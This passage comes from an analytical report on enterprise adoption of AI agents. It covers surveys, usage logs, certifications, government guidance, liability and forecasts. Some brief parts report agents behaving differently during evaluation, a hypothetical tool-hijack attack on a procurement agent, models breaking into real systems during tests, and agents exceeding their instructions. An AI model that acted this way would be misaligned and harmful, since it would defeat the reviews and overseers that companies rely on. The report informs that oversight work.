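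Most teams dealt with unreliable agents by giving them less freedom. In the survey, 68 percent of agents took at most 10 steps before a person intervened, and 47 percent took fewer than five. One team's agent investigated faults in live systems and wrote bug reports, but it had read-only access, so an engineer had to make any change. Over half of the agents served the company's own employees. Interviewees explained that mistakes inside the company do less harm and that someone is on hand to catch them.

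A security leader might say a security review limited the agent to read-only access, while its developer might call that a sensible design for a system that sometimes makes mistakes. Steffen attributes agents' limited autonomy to weak governance rather than to the technology, but EMA didn't ask respondents why each agent had its permissions. Pan and colleagues did ask, and the teams mostly cited reliability. In five of the 20 cases, though, the difficulty of connecting an agent to old systems with their own security and compliance requirements limited what the agent could do or where the team could deploy it. In seven cases, the team relied on expert reviewers because it lacked adequate tests.

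The sample leaves out most failures, because it covers only agents that reached a pilot or production. If a compliance department had refused an agent outright, its developers would not be among the 86. The interviews also took place before many current AI models existed, and more reliable models may have changed the developers' priorities.

*Agentic AI in Industry* (Alvanakis Apostolou, Bosch and Holmström Olsson, 2026) examines why agents that work in experiments don't reach production. It draws on interviews with 16 people at 12 companies that develop software, seven of which have more than 1,000 employees. The researchers placed each company on a scale from 0, where individuals use AI tools on their own, to 5, where agents monitor and repair software by themselves. Seven companies were at Level 1, where the company provides AI assistants. Four were at Level 2, where agents carry out limited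 tasks such as reviewing code or analyzing faults. One was at Level 3, where several agents divide up work under human direction.

The study groups the barriers to going further under two headings. The first, *information asymmetry*, means the agent lacks knowledge that the company's engineers have. Documents may be scattered across departments, or the code may use an in-house language that barely appears in the AI model's training data. Confidentiality rules can make this worse by forcing a company to use a smaller model on its own machines, with access to fewer sources. The second, *qualification absence*, means the company has no automated way to check that an agent's output does what it should. Tests can catch a program that crashes, but not one that runs without errors but is based on a misunderstanding of the requirement.

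One of the Level 2 companies works under safety regulation and built an experimental group of agents to assess risks. The agents broke malfunction scenarios into parts, judged their severity and drew up a table of requirements. The company couldn't use this for safety work because it needed documented limits on the system's behavior, and the system can give different answers to the same question. A participant said that in safety-related fields "you need to know what are the bugs or the weaknesses" in a tool before using it. The assurance requirement stopped the deployment only because nobody could produce the evidence, so a faster review would not have helped.

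The study had 16 participants, recruited through professional networks, so it can't show how common its findings are. It is mainly useful for explaining how one technical weakness can look like a reliability problem to a developer and a compliance problem to a reviewer.

### AI use is not agent use

Official statistics avoid the problem of sponsorship, but they mostly measure AI use in general. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reports that between 17 and 20 percent of American firms used AI from December 2025 to May 2026. Firms answered yes if they had used AI in any business function in the previous two weeks. A shop owner who asked a chatbot to write an advertisement would count, so the figure does not measure how many firms use agents.

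Even for AI in general, estimates of the share of firms using it vary widely. The Federal Reserve (2026) compared the Census Bureau's figure of 18 percent for December 2025 with 78 percent from a survey of business executives a month earlier. The higher figure weights firms by their number of employees, but that explains only part of the gap. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that weighting the Census Bureau's data by employees raises the share from 18 to 32 percent. Among firms that used AI, 57 percent used it in three or fewer business functions.

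In Europe, too, many firms use AI but few use it extensively. In a survey of about 6,000 euro area firms, the ECB found that around 70 percent used AI to some extent, but only 7 percent called their use significant. ONS, the UK's statistics office, found that about 35 percent of British firms with at least 10 employees used AI in June 2026, and that 10 percent of the firms using AI used it extensively. ONS does not yet measure the use of agents, but it is considering how to.

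Forecasters have to rely on private surveys of agent use, which use different definitions. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, found that 40 percent of organizations had agents in production and another 31 percent were running pilots or tests. Forrester's *The State Of Agentic AI In 2026* reports that three-quarters of enterprise leaders say they are adopting agents, but only a small minority have anything in meaningful production beyond glorified chatbots.

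McKinsey's annual survey is more useful because it asked about agents in two successive years. The 2026 survey drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) reports that 40 percent of respondents from organizations with more than $1 billion in revenue said their organizations were scaling agents, up from 27 percent a year earlier. The share among smaller organizations stayed at 22 percent.

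The rise at large organizations corresponds to a speed *r* of about 0.6 a year on a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 percent. Large European firms adopted the cloud at about 0.21 a year, so agents seem to be spreading nearly three times as fast among the companies that probably review them most thoroughly. The comparison is loose, because McKinsey's respondents are not a random sample and may interpret "scaling" differently. It also can't show whether agents would have spread even faster without reviews. Deloitte's respondents expected a much steeper rise, from 23 to 74 percent in two years, which would require an *r* of about 1.1, roughly twice the speed calculated from McKinsey's data for large organizations.

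### How long agents work alone

Usage records show what people let agents do, which may differ from what they say in surveys. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed records from late 2025 and early 2026 of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and of agents that customers had built on its models. A Claude Code run typically lasted about 45 seconds before the agent finished, asked a question or was interrupted. The cutoff for the longest 0.1% of runs rose from under 25 minutes in October 2025 to over 45 minutes in January 2026.

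That length rose smoothly instead of jumping with each new Anthropic model. Anthropic concludes that models could already handle more autonomy than users gave them, and that trust builds gradually with experience. New users let the agent act without step-by-step approval in about 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, which suggests they had switched from approving each step to watching for trouble.

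If trust takes months of practice to build, employees would not immediately give agents full freedom once their company removed its security review. But people who stick with a tool for 750 sessions probably trusted it most from the start, so the difference between new and experienced users may overstate how much trust grows. Anthropic also sells the product and benefits if customers believe they could safely use it more.

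Anthropic's records of its customers' own agents are closer to what a security reviewer sees. Anthropic sampled nearly a million of these agents' actions, such as running a program or sending a message, and used Claude to classify them. It estimated that 80 percent came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person was involved in some way in 73 percent of the actions, and 0.8 percent appeared to be irreversible. Companies were therefore using agents mostly for work that someone could check or undo. The records don't show whether a reviewer had required the safeguards or the developers had added them on their own.

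People were involved in 87 percent of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67 percent of those on highly complex ones. Approving each step becomes impractical when an agent takes hundreds of them, so a company that requires step-by-step approval may in effect bar its agents from long tasks.

These records predate the models released later in 2026. Forrester reports that some agents now run for days or months, though its examples are mostly AI companies and makers of coding tools.

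### Software work and regulated work

Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's sample. No other field, including finance and customer service, accounted for more than a few percent. Counting actions exaggerates software's lead, because a coding agent may edit the same file dozens of times while another agent books a meeting in one step. But software also leads in other data. *How are AI agents used* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many AI models, in which programming accounted for 58 percent of the text processed.

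Agents continued to spread in software development during 2026. In a later study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, Anthropic reported that the share of projects on the code-sharing site GitHub that showed signs of coding agents had more than doubled since late 2025.

McKinsey's survey gives a more balanced comparison because it counts organizations instead of actions. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* reports the following shares of all respondents who were scaling agents in each function.

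| Function | Scaling agents |
|---|---|
| IT | 12% |
| Knowledge management | 11% |
| Software engineering | 10% |
| Service operations | 9% |
| Human resources | 7% |
| Risk, legal and compliance | 5% |
| Strategy and corporate finance | 5% |
| Supply chain and inventory | 5% |
| Manufacturing | 3% |

Agents were about twice as common in IT and software as in legal, compliance and finance work, where a mistake is most likely to concern an auditor or regulator. But they were just as rare in supply chain work and even rarer in manufacturing, so strict oversight can't fully explain the difference. Knowledge management ranked near the top even though it often involves confidential documents.

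Coding also has a technical advantage, because a developer can run the agent's program and a set of tests within minutes and can usually restore the old version if something breaks. Pan and colleagues contrast this with an agent that helps doctors get insurers' approval, whose mistakes may surface only when a patient's treatment is delayed. Software engineers also build the agents, so they tend to start with problems they know.

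Regulated industries have not been late to adopt AI overall. In May 2026, 34 percent of American finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with 20 percent of all firms, according to the U.S. Census Bureau. Finance and banking was also among the most common fields for the agents that Pan and colleagues surveyed. A bank may well use agents to write software and answer staff questions while people still handle its payments. The available statistics don't break down agent use by both industry and function, so they can't show how common this is.

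*Who Delegates to AI* (2026) also suggests that technical ability isn't enough for agents to spread. It matched about 888,000 agent configuration files from public GitHub projects to the tasks of different occupations. Agents were generally more common where AI was more capable, but much less common in the highest-paid and most educated occupations. Licensing and liability could explain some of this, since many of these occupations are regulated. However, surgeons and lawyers rarely publish their work on GitHub, so the data may miss agents they use.

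### Unapproved agents

Several findings suggest that employees commonly run agents without approval, though no survey directly measures how many they run. In the Cequence survey, 47 percent of organizations couldn't reliably list all their agents. In Deloitte's interviews, some leaders had learned that AI models were in production without formal oversight, and one found that nobody had a clear inventory of the company's AI tools. BetaNews' *Rapid adoption of agentic AI runs ahead of security readiness* reports earlier EMA research in which many organizations had deployed agents before adopting a written policy on agents' identities.

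Companies can lose track of agents they approved, so poor records don't prove unapproved use. SecureWorld reports that about 30 percent of the agent pilots in the Cequence survey had ended or stalled, and that most of those kept their access to real systems afterwards.

Official statistics on AI use in general show how much of it goes unrecorded. In Britain, 55 percent of workers said they used AI for work or education, but only 35 percent of firms reported using it. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first includes people at very small firms and those who used AI only to study. In the United States, Bonney and colleagues found that workers sometimes used AI for their tasks at firms that had not formally adopted it.

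Employees can probably use agents less freely than chatbots. An accounts clerk could let an agent read her email and update her spreadsheets without asking anyone, but she couldn't connect it to the bank's payment system unless she already controlled that connection. Companies don't always maintain this limit. In the Cequence survey, nearly 11 percent of respondents said agents receive all the permissions of whoever deploys them. At such a company, an agent installed by an IT administrator could change almost anything.

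Reviews look more restrictive than they are when unapproved use isn't counted. In the federal cloud program, roughly three in ten of the uses that agencies reported were outside the official process, and surveys of agents may miss similar use. But unapproved agents can also lead to stricter reviews, for example if one deletes a database and the security team then restricts all the others.

### Later, narrower or fewer

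The evidence most strongly supports the finding that companies narrow agents' permissions. Security leaders report reducing them, developers say they limit agents' freedom, and usage records show safeguards on most agents' actions. These sources agree despite their different interests and methods. They differ mainly on the reason, since developers stress reliability and security leaders stress risk, so only part of the narrowing is an effect of assurance requirements.

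Delays are also common, but the evidence on their length is weaker because it comes largely from one survey, whose sponsor sells a solution to such delays. An average of two or three months is plausible for organizations like those EMA surveyed, which have security leaders and formal approvals. Smaller companies may have no review, or may wait longer because nobody on staff knows how to do one.

There is little sign that reviews have kept many companies from using agents altogether. In EMA's two surveys, 1.3 and 2.5 percent of organizations had paused. Both samples leave out companies that never considered agents, so official surveys about AI in general provide better evidence on non-users. In North Carolina, about 63 percent of the businesses that did not plan to use AI said it didn't apply to their work, according to the Independent Tribune. Far fewer cited lack of knowledge or concerns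 about privacy or security. American firms gave similar answers about the cloud in 2019.

Firms' predictions also suggest that reviews did not unexpectedly block many of them from using AI. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of American firms expected to use AI within six months, and just over 21 percent reported using it in the second quarter of 2026, according to TechInformed's account of a government working paper. If many firms had been unexpectedly blocked, actual use should have fallen below the predicted level. But firms that expected a difficult review may already have answered no, and many that answered yes may not have been thinking of agents.

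Mascellino reports that security concerns were a major factor in 48.5 percent of the stalled pilots in the Cequence survey. Since about 30 percent of pilots had stalled or ended, security contributed to stopping roughly 15 percent of all pilots. A large company with 20 pilots might lose three of them this way and still count as an adopter, so the loss would appear in measures of how extensively companies use agents.

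### Reliability, integration and cost

People tend to name the obstacle closest to their own job, as they did in the cloud surveys.

| Survey | Who answered | Most common obstacle | Other obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steffen | IT and security leaders | Security reviews (55%) | Infrastructure costs (47%) |
| McKinsey | People responsible for AI governance, risk or investment | Security and risk concerns (nearly two-thirds) | Regulatory uncertainty and technical limits, well behind |
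| Pan and colleagues | Developers of agents | Technical performance (38%) | Compliance (17%) |
| Forrester | Enterprise leaders and system architects | Uncertain financial return | Weak governance, confusion over products, cost of audits |
| ONS | British firms, on AI in general | Lack of expertise | Cost; regulation less often |

The top result in EMA's survey partly reflects the answers it offered. Respondents could choose from seven bottlenecks, four of which concerned security reviews, compliance or access to data. None of the seven covered unreliable output or the difficulty of connecting AI to old systems. The ONS survey may instead understate regulatory barriers, because it leaves out finance and insurance firms and public health services, where regulation probably matters most. Of the British firms it covered, 41 percent reported no barriers.

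Integration can take far longer than a typical review. Deloitte says that projects estimated to take three months can stretch to 18 once integration difficulties emerge. That is an extreme case, but the 15 extra months are several times the typical delay in EMA's survey. A three-month review that ran alongside such slow integration would add little delay. In software work, where an agent often needs only the code and a place to run it, the same review would be more likely to delay the launch.

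Running costs restrict fewer companies. In McKinsey's survey, about 20 percent of respondents said operating costs limited their organization's use of AI. Doubts about the return seem to matter more, and restricting an agent's permissions can add to them. If an agent can only draft payments for a person to check, the company pays for both the agent and the person, and may reasonably conclude that the project isn't worth expanding.

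Reliability is the hardest constraint to separate from assurance, because a more reliable agent would need fewer restrictions and would also pass review more easily. Abolishing the review would not help the seven teams that Pan and colleagues found relying on experts because they lacked good tests. Those teams would still need someone to check the agent's work. Better tests would help both developers and reviewers, so they could increase adoption more than faster approval would.

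Some of the cost of agents comes from compliance. Forrester reports that a company has to log every autonomous action and be able to defend it to an auditor, and that this currently costs too much. Even Bank of New York, which Forrester considers a leader among regulated companies, has not gotten all the value it hoped for from agents. An executive at such a bank might say in a survey that agents don't pay for themselves, when part of the expense is producing the evidence that auditors require.

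## Standards and official guidance for agents

Audit evidence costs more to produce when nobody has agreed on what it should contain. By December 2026, vendors of AI agents could obtain several certificates, and governments had published a good deal of guidance. Most of these certificates and guidance documents covered how companies manage AI in general, and very few gave reviewers a test that a particular agent could pass or fail.

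### Certificates a vendor can obtain

The International Organization for Standardization published ISO/IEC 42001 in December 2023, when companies could buy few agents. To be certified, a vendor has to set up policies and procedures for governing its AI. The standard covers how an organization manages AI rather than the details of specific applications (ISO, 2023). Even if the invoice agent's vendor fully deserved its certificate, the manufacturer would still not know how often the agent pays the wrong supplier.

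The Cloud Security Alliance's *AI Controls Matrix* (2025) goes into more technical detail, listing 243 control objectives for cloud-based AI systems. A later version has 247, including 13 on protecting the model itself.

The Cloud Security Alliance (2025) launched a related program, STAR for AI, in October 2025. At Level 1, a vendor publishes its own answers to a questionnaire based on the matrix. At Level 2, it adds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and submits its answers for scoring. A month later, the Cloud Security Alliance (2025) named Microsoft and the customer-service software company Zendesk as the first to reach Level 2. Outside auditors check a Level 2 vendor's general management of AI, but the vendor still supplies the details about particular controls.

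In October 2026, the AICPA, which created SOC 2, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) introduced a joint certification. They describe it as the first comprehensive, independent review of the business risk from AI systems and agents (Bramwell, 2026, *AICPA, AIUC Team on AI Assurance Certification*). According to The Professions Cloud's *AICPA's New AI Assurance (SOC 2 + AIUC-1)* (2026), it combines a SOC 2 examination with AIUC's own standard, AIUC-1. In December, it was still too early to tell whether buyers would accept the certification in place of their own reviews.

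### What governments advise

Singapore launched a framework for agents in January 2026. *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), a press release from the ministry MDDI, says companies should pick suitable uses, limit what agents can access and do, and decide at which points a person must approve an action. They should also test their agents and train the people who use them. Compliance is voluntary, but companies remain legally accountable for what their agents do, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

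In February 2026 NIST began a program to encourage industry-led standards, open protocols and research on agents' security and identity. *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* warned of "stunted adoption" if companies lack confidence in agents' reliability and agents can't work with one another. This is close to Akerlof's argument, since it treats a lack of credible assurance as the obstacle. But voluntary standards can become conditions of sale. The law firm Pillsbury advised financial institutions to comment early, before such standards influence procurement requirements and supervisors' actions.

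The most cautious advice came on May 1, when CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, released joint guidance with the US National Security Agency and cybersecurity agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the UK. The Australian edition, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026), tells organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. A manufacturer that followed this literally would not let its invoice agent release payments.

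The agencies describe a company that gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and checks the agent's permissions only once, at the start. An attacker takes over a minor tool that the agent uses and gains the agent's permissions through it. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments without setting off an alert, because the records show a trusted agent at work.

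Britain's financial regulator was far more encouraging about the cloud in 2016 than the May guidance is about agents. But the agencies behind the May guidance do recommend giving an agent more access and autonomy in stages, and reversing a step if the agent fails. A company could therefore treat "low-risk tasks only" as a starting point, although a cautious reviewer could quote the same sentence to refuse the next stage.

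American bank supervisors have said less about what an agent must do, and their 2026 statements on models, outside vendors and AI set no binding rules.

### The EU's postponed duties

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applications and scoring people's credit, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. An agent that screens applicants would face these duties, but one that pays suppliers probably would not.

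Most of the high-risk duties were due to start on August 2, 2026. EU lawmakers postponed them with an amendment that took effect on July 27, six days before the deadline, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The duties now start on December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and on August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery or medical devices.

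The delay occurred partly because the technical standards weren't ready. Under the act, a company that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the matching legal duty, which avoids much of the argument about what the law requires. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research briefing updated in October 2026, the European Commission asked for the standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published one standard, on quality management, in October 2026 and were still working on the rest.

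The postponement gives a company 16 more months to use an applicant-screening agent without meeting the high-risk duties. But the company still can't estimate well what compliance will cost once those duties apply. By Dixit and Pindyck's reasoning, the later date may therefore speed up cheap projects while companies still put off some expensive ones, such as an agent that takes a year to connect to personnel records.

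### How quickly the guidance came

A comparison with the cloud needs a start date for agents. October 2024 is a reasonable choice because the business-software company Salesforce put its Agentforce product on general sale that month. Ordinary companies could then buy agents from an established vendor, much as they could rent computing from Amazon in 2006. An earlier candidate is March 2023, when a developer released AutoGPT, a free program that let an AI model pursue a goal step by step, but it was an experiment that few companies would have trusted with their finances. Starting in March 2023 would add 19 months to every lag, while starting in May 2025, when Anthropic made its coding agent generally available, would subtract seven.

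| Date | Standard, guidance or law | Force | Months after October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary certificate | 10 months before |
| July 2025 | AI Controls Matrix | Voluntary | 9 |
| October 2025 | STAR for AI | Voluntary | 12 |
| January 2026 | Singapore's framework for agents | Voluntary | 15 |
| February 2026 | NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative | Program to develop standards | 16 |
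| April 2026 | US bank supervisors' guidance on models | Non-binding; excludes agents | 18 |
| May 2026 | *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* | Non-binding | 19 |
| September 2026 | US bank supervisors' proposal on outside vendors | Draft; non-binding | 23 |
| October 2026 | AICPA and AIUC certification | Voluntary | 24 |
| November 2026 | OCC's framework for examiners | No enforceable standards | 25 |
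| September 2027 | Vietnam's deadline for high-risk AI in finance | Law | 35 |
| December 2027 | EU duties for stand-alone high-risk AI | Law | 38 |
| August 2028 | EU duties for high-risk AI in regulated products | Law | 46 |

US bank examiners issued their first statement on the cloud six years after Amazon launched its cloud service. The OCC's framework came about two years after agents went on sale, or less than four years even if we count from AutoGPT. Accountants also moved faster on agents than on the cloud. SOC 2 appeared about five years after Amazon's launch, while the AICPA's certification for agents appeared two years after agents went on sale. The lags for ISO/IEC 42001 and the EU's law are less informative because work on both began before companies could buy agents.

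Relative to adoption, the guidance for agents was not especially early. It appeared in May, while McKinsey was surveying large organizations, 40 percent of which said they were scaling agents. Britain's regulator published its cloud guidance in 2016, and the share of large EU enterprises using the cloud was 35 percent in 2014 and 56 percent in 2018. The two measures differ too much for a close comparison, but in both cases official advice reached many large companies after they had started using the technology.

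### Why agents are hard to attest

In August 2026 SOC 2 still had no criteria specific to AI. A vendor and its auditor can include AI in an examination, and the accounting firm KPMG lists model reliability, data quality and bias among the risks they may need to consider. One vendor might include controls on the payments its agent can make and on how it tests new models, while another includes only controls on passwords, backups and access to its offices. Both could receive clean reports, and a customer who asked only whether they "have SOC 2" would not learn about this difference.

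The AICPA is revising its SOC 2 criteria. CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Proposes Update of SOC 2 Trust Services Criteria* (2026) gives January 15, 2027 as the deadline for comments on the draft. In November the institute also proposed changes to how vendors describe their systems in SOC 2 reports, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *AICPA Seeks Feedback on Proposed Updates to SOC 2 Description Criteria* (2026). Reports that follow the final versions will come later than the versions themselves, since a Type II report usually covers at least three months.

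Auditors also learn less from small samples when they check agents. Checking 25 former employees' accounts can tell an auditor a lot about a control that closes accounts automatically, because such a control tends to work every time or fail often. An agent may fail rarely and unpredictably. If it misdirects one payment in 1,000, an auditor who checks 25 payments has a 2.5 percent chance of finding a mistake, and would need to check about 3,000 for a 95 percent chance. The cybersecurity agencies also warn that an agent can act differently on identical instructions and may change its behavior during an evaluation.

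A fixed limit is much easier to audit than an agent's judgment. If ordinary software blocks every payment above $10,000 that lacks a person's approval, an auditor can test the block like any other control. Vendors who need a clean report therefore have a reason to restrict an agent instead of trying to prove that its judgment is good. This may explain some of the narrow permissions that companies give their agents.

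Auditors also want to know who authorized an action, and with agents this can be hard to establish. In one of the Australian Signals Directorate's examples, approving a payment is split among several agents: one plans, one looks up information and one carries out the decision. If they pay the wrong amount, the company may not be able to tell which agent caused the error, let alone which employee should answer for it. *CAGE-1* (Sure, 2026) gives a simpler case, in which a procurement agent picks the right supplier but acts under the wrong person's authority. An ordinary log would show only that the payment went out. The paper proposes that a company's systems check the authority for each important action before it takes effect, and keep a record of the check.

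Vendors may also replace the model during the months that a Type II report covers. If the period runs from April to September and the vendor switches models on July 1, a test from May applies to an agent that customers no longer use. The auditor can still check whether the vendor tested the new model before the switch. That is useful evidence about the vendor's procedures, but it doesn't show that the new model handles invoices as well as the old one.

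Tuan and Sanyal point out that aviation and medical devices have had standards for verifying software for years. The aviation standard, DO-178C, sorts software into five levels. At the strictest level, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. For a program that pays an invoice only if the supplier is approved and the amount is under a limit, three tests are enough: one where both conditions hold, one where only the first fails, and one where only the second fails. The medical standard, IEC 62304, has three safety classes. Enterprise agents had no equivalent in June 2026, and these methods would be hard to copy because a language model's decisions don't come from a list of conditions that testers can work through.

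Tuan and Sanyal generated tests from the rules an agent must follow. Each regulation gets at least one test in which the agent should apply it and one in which the agent should catch a violation, plus tests just above and below any numerical threshold. Across four industries, these tests covered 48.3 percent of the regulatory requirements, compared with 33.1 percent for a common method that builds tests around imaginary users. The advantage over asking an AI model to write tests was not statistically reliable. The best method still left about half of the requirements untested, so a bank could not rely on it alone.

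### Who answers for an agent's acts

Courts have begun to decide who is responsible when an automated system causes harm. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2024 case in which a Canadian tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. In another case that year, a US court let a claim proceed on the theory that Workday, whose software screens job applicants, had acted as the employers' agent in the legal sense. Vendors may therefore be liable as well as the companies that use their software.

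These cases don't settle how the vendor and its customer should divide a loss. If the invoice agent sends $400,000 to a fraudster and the contract caps the vendor's liability at one year's fees, $60,000, the manufacturer bears the other $340,000 unless it has insurance or recovers the money. A SOC 2 report doesn't change that division, so a company's lawyers may object to an agent that its security team has approved.

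Blycha and colleagues see a wider "legal attribution gap". Existing technical protocols can show that an agent had permission to enter a system, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether somebody validly authorized it to act. They propose a public registry that ties each agent to a responsible person or company. They also warn that making companies liable for everything their agents do would hinder adoption if companies had no practical way to manage or insure the risk.

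The gap is probably small for the manufacturer's single agent, which has an obvious owner. It is larger when agents from several companies negotiate with one another and reach a result that none of the companies asked for. Clear responsibility would not necessarily speed adoption, since clear rules on electronic evidence made hospitals slower to buy electronic records.

### Banks and other companies' agents

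An agent that has passed its owner's review may still need access to somebody else's systems. The invoice agent, for example, has to connect to the manufacturer's bank to pay suppliers. If it logs in with the treasurer's password, the bank can't easily tell it from a thief who has stolen the password. The bank may therefore block all automated logins, including those its customers want.

The May guidance could encourage banks to do this. The agencies advise organizations to keep a registry of trusted agents and deny access to any agent that isn't in it. The advice mainly concerns an organization's own agents, but a bank that also applied it to outside agents would block its customers' agents by default. Blycha and colleagues also argue that organizations should admit only registered agents, which would currently exclude nearly all agents.

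A bank can offer a safer route, such as a connection that lets an agent prepare payments for a person to release in the bank's own app. The manufacturer would then save less labor than it had planned. Because the restriction came from the bank, the manufacturer's internal records would show a quick approval, and a survey of its security team would find no delay. Like the SET card-payment system, the agent is fully useful only when both sides accept it.

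### Limits on the models themselves

Governments can also restrict the AI models that agents run on. A restriction affects all of a model's customers at once, even those that have carefully reviewed their own agents. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). OpenAI also limited the initial release of a model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request.

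A 19-day withdrawal is too short to matter much in a multi-year adoption forecast, especially if customers can fall back on an older model, but it can still disrupt assurance. A vendor whose agent used one of the withdrawn models would have had to change models in June and perhaps again in July, and both changes could fall within one Type II period. Customers who want protection against another withdrawal may ask vendors to support two models, which gives reviewers two versions of the agent to test.

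An executive order from the same month called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare considers the result a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. This access would delay each new model by at most about a month, and by less if developers provided it while still testing the model themselves. Companies could keep using existing models in the meantime. Blocking a release would matter more, because it could hold back the reliability improvements that many companies are waiting for.

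### Did the 2026 incidents bring new requirements?

Several serious incidents became public in the second half of 2026. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance program, in June, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September.

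The first official responses mostly repeated existing advice. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) responded to an agent incident by referring to the risks it had described in May. It again recommended using agents for low-risk tasks, limiting their access and having a person approve their actions. By November, Information Age was reporting plans for a crackdown in Australia, but these are not yet binding.

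California sued OpenAI on November 16 over several alleged cyberattacks involving its agents and models, Blycha and colleagues report, including one in July that affected Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The state alleges that OpenAI developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about safety. If California wins, the immediate duties will probably fall on OpenAI and other developers rather than on companies that use agents.

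The AICPA's certification and the OCC's framework also followed the incidents, but timing alone doesn't show that the incidents caused them. The AICPA and AIUC may have begun their work months earlier, and bank supervisors already had reason to address agents because banks were using them. By early December, none of these responses had created a new legal duty for ordinary companies that use agents.

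The incidents may still have raised the standard that companies must meet under existing law. Blycha and colleagues argue that once reports of agents exceeding their instructions are public, a company can no longer claim that such harm was unforeseeable. Directors could perhaps have pleaded ignorance of the risk when approving a payment agent in 2024, but they now have more reason to insist on spending limits, records and a way to shut the agent off, even if no regulator has asked for them.

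## What this implies for forecasts of agent deployment

Published forecasts for AI agents range from slow diffusion over decades to a surge in 2027. They differ less on security reviews than this range suggests, partly because they are forecasts of different things.

### Slow diffusion where mistakes are costly

In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They expect it to keep spreading slowly in tasks where mistakes have serious consequences. They also warn against counting users without measuring how much they use the technology. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but they used it for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

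Narayanan and Kapoor's evidence on serious mistakes comes from about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting crime or child maltreatment. Most use simple statistical methods that are decades old. They attribute this largely to safety, because developers can't test a complex model for every situation it will meet. In their view, regulation often enforces justified caution. If so, scrapping the rules would speed up deployment less than critics of regulation expect. But some organizations may have kept simple models because complex ones predicted little better.

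The risk of serious harm doesn't always keep poorly tested products out of use. The medical-software company Epic sold hospitals a tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases when hospitals used it. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which a doctor would do only after suspecting an infection.

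Narayanan and Kapoor kept their view in 2026 but added evidence from software development, where adoption has been exceptionally rapid and regulatory barriers are few. *Why AI hasn't replaced software engineers, and won't*, a June post in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, cites a study of 100,000 developers. With agents, the developers wrote eight times as many lines of code but released only 30 percent more software. People still had to decide what to build, check the result and take responsibility for it. Agents can therefore produce much more than organizations put into use, even without much regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor expect liability law and industry rules to slow adoption further in other professions, and they want to strengthen these barriers to keep people accountable.

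*What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the text of a July keynote, says Narayanan and Kapoor's framework holds unless there is a discontinuity, such as AI that improves itself. In November, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan still expected human and organizational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities would (*The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, 2026). Narayanan and Kapoor's original forecast gives no probabilities or adoption percentages, so it is hard to say what level of agent use in 2028 would count against it.

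### A fast scenario and its revisions

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) describes a much faster future through a month-by-month story about a fictional company, OpenBrain. In July 2027, OpenBrain releases a cheap AI system that can do remote office work. By then, companies have nearly stopped hiring programmers, and demand for consultants who integrate AI into businesses is higher than ever. Outside evaluators receive the system only a week before its release, and their preliminary results suggest that it is extremely dangerous. Business customers' security reviews play no part in this episode. The story does include some friction in government. The US Defense Department starts contracting with OpenBrain in late 2026, but bureaucracy and procurement rules slow the integration.

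The AI Futures Project, which wrote the AI 2027 scenario, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In July 2025, it pushed back its median date for an AI that outperforms the best human programmers by a year and a half. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, February 2026) estimated that progress on measurable predictions was running at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (AI Futures Project, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for full automation of coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, August 2026) put progress at roughly 70 to 90 percent of the scenario's pace.

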